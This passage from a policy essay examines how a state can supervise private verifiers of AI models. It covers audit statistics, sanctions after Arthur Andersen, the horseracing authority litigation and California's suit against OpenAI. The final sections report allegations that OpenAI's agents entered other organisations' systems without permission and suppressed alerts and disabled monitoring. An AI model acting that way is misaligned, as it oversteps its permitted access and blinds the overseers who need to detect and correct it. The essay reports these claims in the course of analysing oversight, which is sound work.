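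The last sign could mean that either side is using findings to bargain. If verifiers had to log each finding on the day they made it and explain every later change, the supervisor would have a record to check.

Signs are more informative in combination. If verification is making developers more careful, as Bova and colleagues' model predicts, failures should become rarer. But if back-checks keep finding missed faults while failures become rarer, lax verification is a better explanation.

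### What twelve audits can prove

Consider an invented scheme in which three verifiers audit twelve developers once a year, four each. A quarter of the developers have a serious fault. A careful verifier finds every such fault and a lax one finds a fifth of them, so a careful verifier fails 25% of its clients on average and a lax one fails 5%. The chance that a verifier passes everyone is then:

(1 − failure rate)^number of audits

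| Period | Careful verifier passes everyone | Lax verifier passes everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One year, 4 audits | 32% | 81% |
| Two years, 8 audits | 10% | 66% |
| Three years, 12 audits | 3% | 54% |

Even if all three verifiers are careful, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will pass all its clients in a given year. A supervisor that opened a disciplinary case whenever this happened would accuse a careful verifier in most years.

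A clean record is still some evidence that a verifier is lax. If the supervisor initially thought there was a 20% chance that a particular verifier was lax, one clean year should raise that to about 39%, and three clean years to about 81%. An 81% chance would justify a thorough investigation but hardly the loss of a licence. By then, a verifier that was probably lax would also have checked three years of models.

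Repeating whole audits would often fail to expose the lax verifier. A repeat audit of one of its clients reveals a miss only if the client has a fault (a 25% chance), the verifier missed it (80%) and the back-checker finds it (assumed to be 90%). The chance of all three is 18%, so repeating all four of the verifier's audits would give the supervisor only a 55% chance of catching the verifier.

It is no easier to tell whether developers switch verifiers to punish bad reports. Suppose three of the twelve developers fail, and three developers change verifiers the following year, including two that failed. If failing had no effect on switching, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least two of the three switchers had failed.

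The supervisor can do better by checking individual tests instead of whole audits. If each audit contains 50 tests, a verifier with four clients reports 200 results a year, and a back-checker could repeat 40 of them. A verifier that misreported a random tenth of its results would have about a 98% chance of having at least one caught. The supervisor would want to see several wrong results, because one could be an honest mistake. This method would also miss a verifier that ran its tests properly but left out the ones that mattered.

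The supervisor could get still more data by planting 20 known faults in a test model and giving it to each verifier. A verifier that normally finds 90% of such faults would find 13 or fewer in about one test in 400, while one that normally finds half would do so in 94% of tests. These figures assume that each fault is found or missed independently, but a verifier that misses one fault may also miss similar ones. Verifiers might also work harder than usual if they recognised the test.

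Excessive fees are easier to detect than lax audits. If a verifier's fee rises from $2 million to $2.6 million while its hours and wages rise by 10%, the supervisor can question the increase without statistical analysis, though it needs honest accounts and a way to tell whether the extra hours were necessary. In a small scheme, officials could therefore probably detect capture by the enforcer sooner than capture of the enforcer, as long as they collected these figures.

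### Sanctions after Arthur Andersen

A supervisor must be able to punish a verifier without stopping verification altogether. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron. The firm had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. Clients left quickly, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had been wrong, but by then little of the firm remained.

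Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. In 2003 the GAO, which investigates for Congress, calculated that the four audited 78% of American listed companies, which accounted for 99% of all listed companies' sales. If a multinational bought consulting from one of the four and its rival used another, it might have only two realistic choices of auditor.

Prosecutors had to consider this when they next caught a big firm. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped rich clients evade at least $2.5 billion in taxes. It paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if it met the terms of the deal. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. KPMG survived, although its offence was arguably the more deliberate. When a government removes one firm,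 the remaining firms become harder to remove.

The invented scheme would have this problem from the beginning. If the state removes one of the three verifiers, the other two must cover twelve audits between them. If each can manage five, two developers will have no verifier. The state would have to let them operate unchecked, shut them down though they had done nothing wrong, or leave the bad verifier in place. A verifier that knows this has less to fear from breaking the rules.

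Milder sanctions would make the threat more believable. The supervisor could fine or ban the people responsible, stop the verifier from taking new clients, or take away one kind of work, such as testing for biological risks. It could also put an outside manager in charge. In case a verifier has to close, every verifier should keep its records in a form that a successor can use, and the state should help its honest staff move to other verifiers. This would preserve the staff's knowledge, which is most of what a state needs from a verifier.

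### Horseracing and the limits of delegation

Some schemes, such as Hadfield and Clark's, would let private enforcers impose penalties as well as report faults. American courts disagree about whether Congress can delegate that much power to private bodies. In 2020 Congress recognised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. After several scandals, these rules replaced state rules that varied. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it.

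Racehorse owners and trainers challenged the law. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Authority's power to make rules was unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject the Authority's policy choices. Congress then allowed the FTC to cancel, change or add to the rules, and the courts that have considered the new version accept it.

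Courts are still divided over enforcement. On 11 June 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges struck down the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The FTC can review a fine after the Authority has imposed it, but it does not decide whom the Authority investigates, searches, charges or sues. The judges reasoned that if car enthusiasts stopped speeding drivers and wrote tickets that the mayor could later cancel, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law.

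One of the court's examples shows why late review may not help much. A vet forgot to remove two buckets of a newly prohibited substance from a trailer, and the Authority's investigators found them two weeks after the prohibition began. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice, even though the Authority accepted that the substance had been bought long before it was prohibited. Penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends them, so people may serve much of a ban before they win an appeal. Many will settle instead, and then no public official examines the case. An AI verifier that could suspend a developer's model at once could pressure the developer to settle in the same way.

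The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the enforcement powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could supervise every part of enforcement by making rules, such as rules against excessive searches and subpoenas. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency can't use its rules to rewrite the division of work that Congress chose. The courts disagree partly about whether a power to supervise counts as supervision before anyone has used it. In a case about North Carolina's dental board, the Supreme Court held that an unused power to supervise is not enough for antitrust immunity.

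The Fifth Circuit has suspended the effect of its own ruling, so the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority continues to work in most of that region, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons. In May, Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (*Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026, Supreme Court docket). The Authority's response is dated 28 August (*Certificate of Compliance*, 2026). Daily Racing Form reported that the Authority called its defeat in the Fifth Circuit "expected" and hopes the Supreme Court will decide the question.

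These cases concern Congress's power to delegate. A state legislature's power to delegate depends mainly on the state's own constitution, and states differ. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the delegation of power to a private foundation of cotton growers, which could charge farmers for pest control and have their crops destroyed if they didn't pay. The court considered, among other things, whether public officials reviewed the foundation's decisions and whether its members had a financial interest in them. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the states. Horse owners also made a due process claim, but a trial court found they had not shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that the claim failed.

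The Fifth Circuit contrasted the Authority with FINRA, the private regulator of brokers. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause and end its role. The FTC can do none of these things to the Authority. A supervisor needs the same powers as the SEC to deal with a captured enforcer, whatever the Constitution requires.

Private advice is much easier to defend in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate what telephone companies owe to a public fund, because a federal agency could revise the figures before they took effect. An AI verifier that tests models and recommends penalties for an official to decide would be more like that company than like the Authority. But unless the official has enough time and knowledge to disagree, the arrangement will not restrain the verifier, even though it will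 satisfy a judge.

The Authority's fees have also been disputed. Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million. FBT Gibbons reports that in April 2026 a federal trial court found the Authority's formula, which charged more where prize money was higher, "arbitrary and capricious". The Authority now charges by the number of horses that start. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September the company asked the FTC to investigate the Authority's governance, transparency and control of its technology. A company with a large bill has an obvious reason to complain, so its letter is weak evidence against the Authority. But the court ruling did change the formula, and companies that pay a private enforcer should be able to have their fees reviewed without spending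 years in litigation.

### Keeping a public fallback

If a state can't examine an AI model itself, it must take its verifiers' word for most things, including how good the other verifiers are. The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that delegation makes this problem worse, because officials who delegate have less reason to keep up with the technology. He would allow private governance only alongside a serious effort to build the state's own abilities. Leicht was writing in 2025 about the early version of SB 813, which offered protection from lawsuits, but his point about lost expertise applies at least as well to compulsory verification.

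The UK's AI Security Institute has staff who can test leading models, but it relies mostly on companies' cooperation and can't fine a developer or block a model. The European Commission has stronger legal powers under the AI Act. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, demand access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A fallback needs both staff like the institute's and legal powers of access like the Commission's.

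A small public team would be enough to make the threat of removing a verifier credible. In the invented scheme, removing one verifier leaves two audits undone, so the team would need to be able to carry out two audits a year. In ordinary years it could do the back-checks and prepare models with planted faults. It would then know the developers' systems before an emergency, and the state would not be paying experts to wait for one. The main obstacle would be hiring, since the verifiers need the same scarce experts.

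California has no such team yet. Wiblin urges the legislature to fund the agencies that would write standards, license evaluators and act on their findings, and to begin hiring soon. The November plan would also let the state, but not verifiers, order a developer to shut down a model immediately if danger were imminent and the developer wasn't already acting. But officials without technical staff would have to rely on a verifier or the developer to tell them whether the danger was real.

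### California's suit against OpenAI

California can already enforce older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

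OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes the company as saying it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the attack. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's lack of openness still hides the full extent of its violations.

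The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000, which is a small sum for the company. It could be much larger if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement, as California courts have done in other cases. Other remedies could matter more. The state also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct, and orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

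Unlike OpenAI's four evaluators, Bonta can serve the company with an investigative subpoena, as his office did in October, and can ask a judge to change how the company works even if it objects. But he acted four months after the attack, and much of his evidence came from the company. The figure of 80 comes from what OpenAI told his office, and the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that its own agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Companies that expect their disclosures to be used in a complaint may disclose less, so a state that uses them this way should also make the most important ones compulsory.

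Public enforcers have conflicts of interest too. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to be gentle with AI companies, or harsher with one than with another. California's suit against OpenAI is some evidence that it has not been gentle. Enforcement also does not depend on California alone, since at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

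If Bonta wins, someone will have to check whether OpenAI's monitoring and test environments meet the court's order. Judges lack the time and training to do this themselves, and they often appoint an outside monitor at the defendant's expense. The most likely candidates would be organisations like those OpenAI has already given access. A monitor that reported to the judge would no longer depend on OpenAI for that access, and OpenAI could not dismiss it. The court would therefore need to approve the monitor's fees and decide in advance when its work would end.
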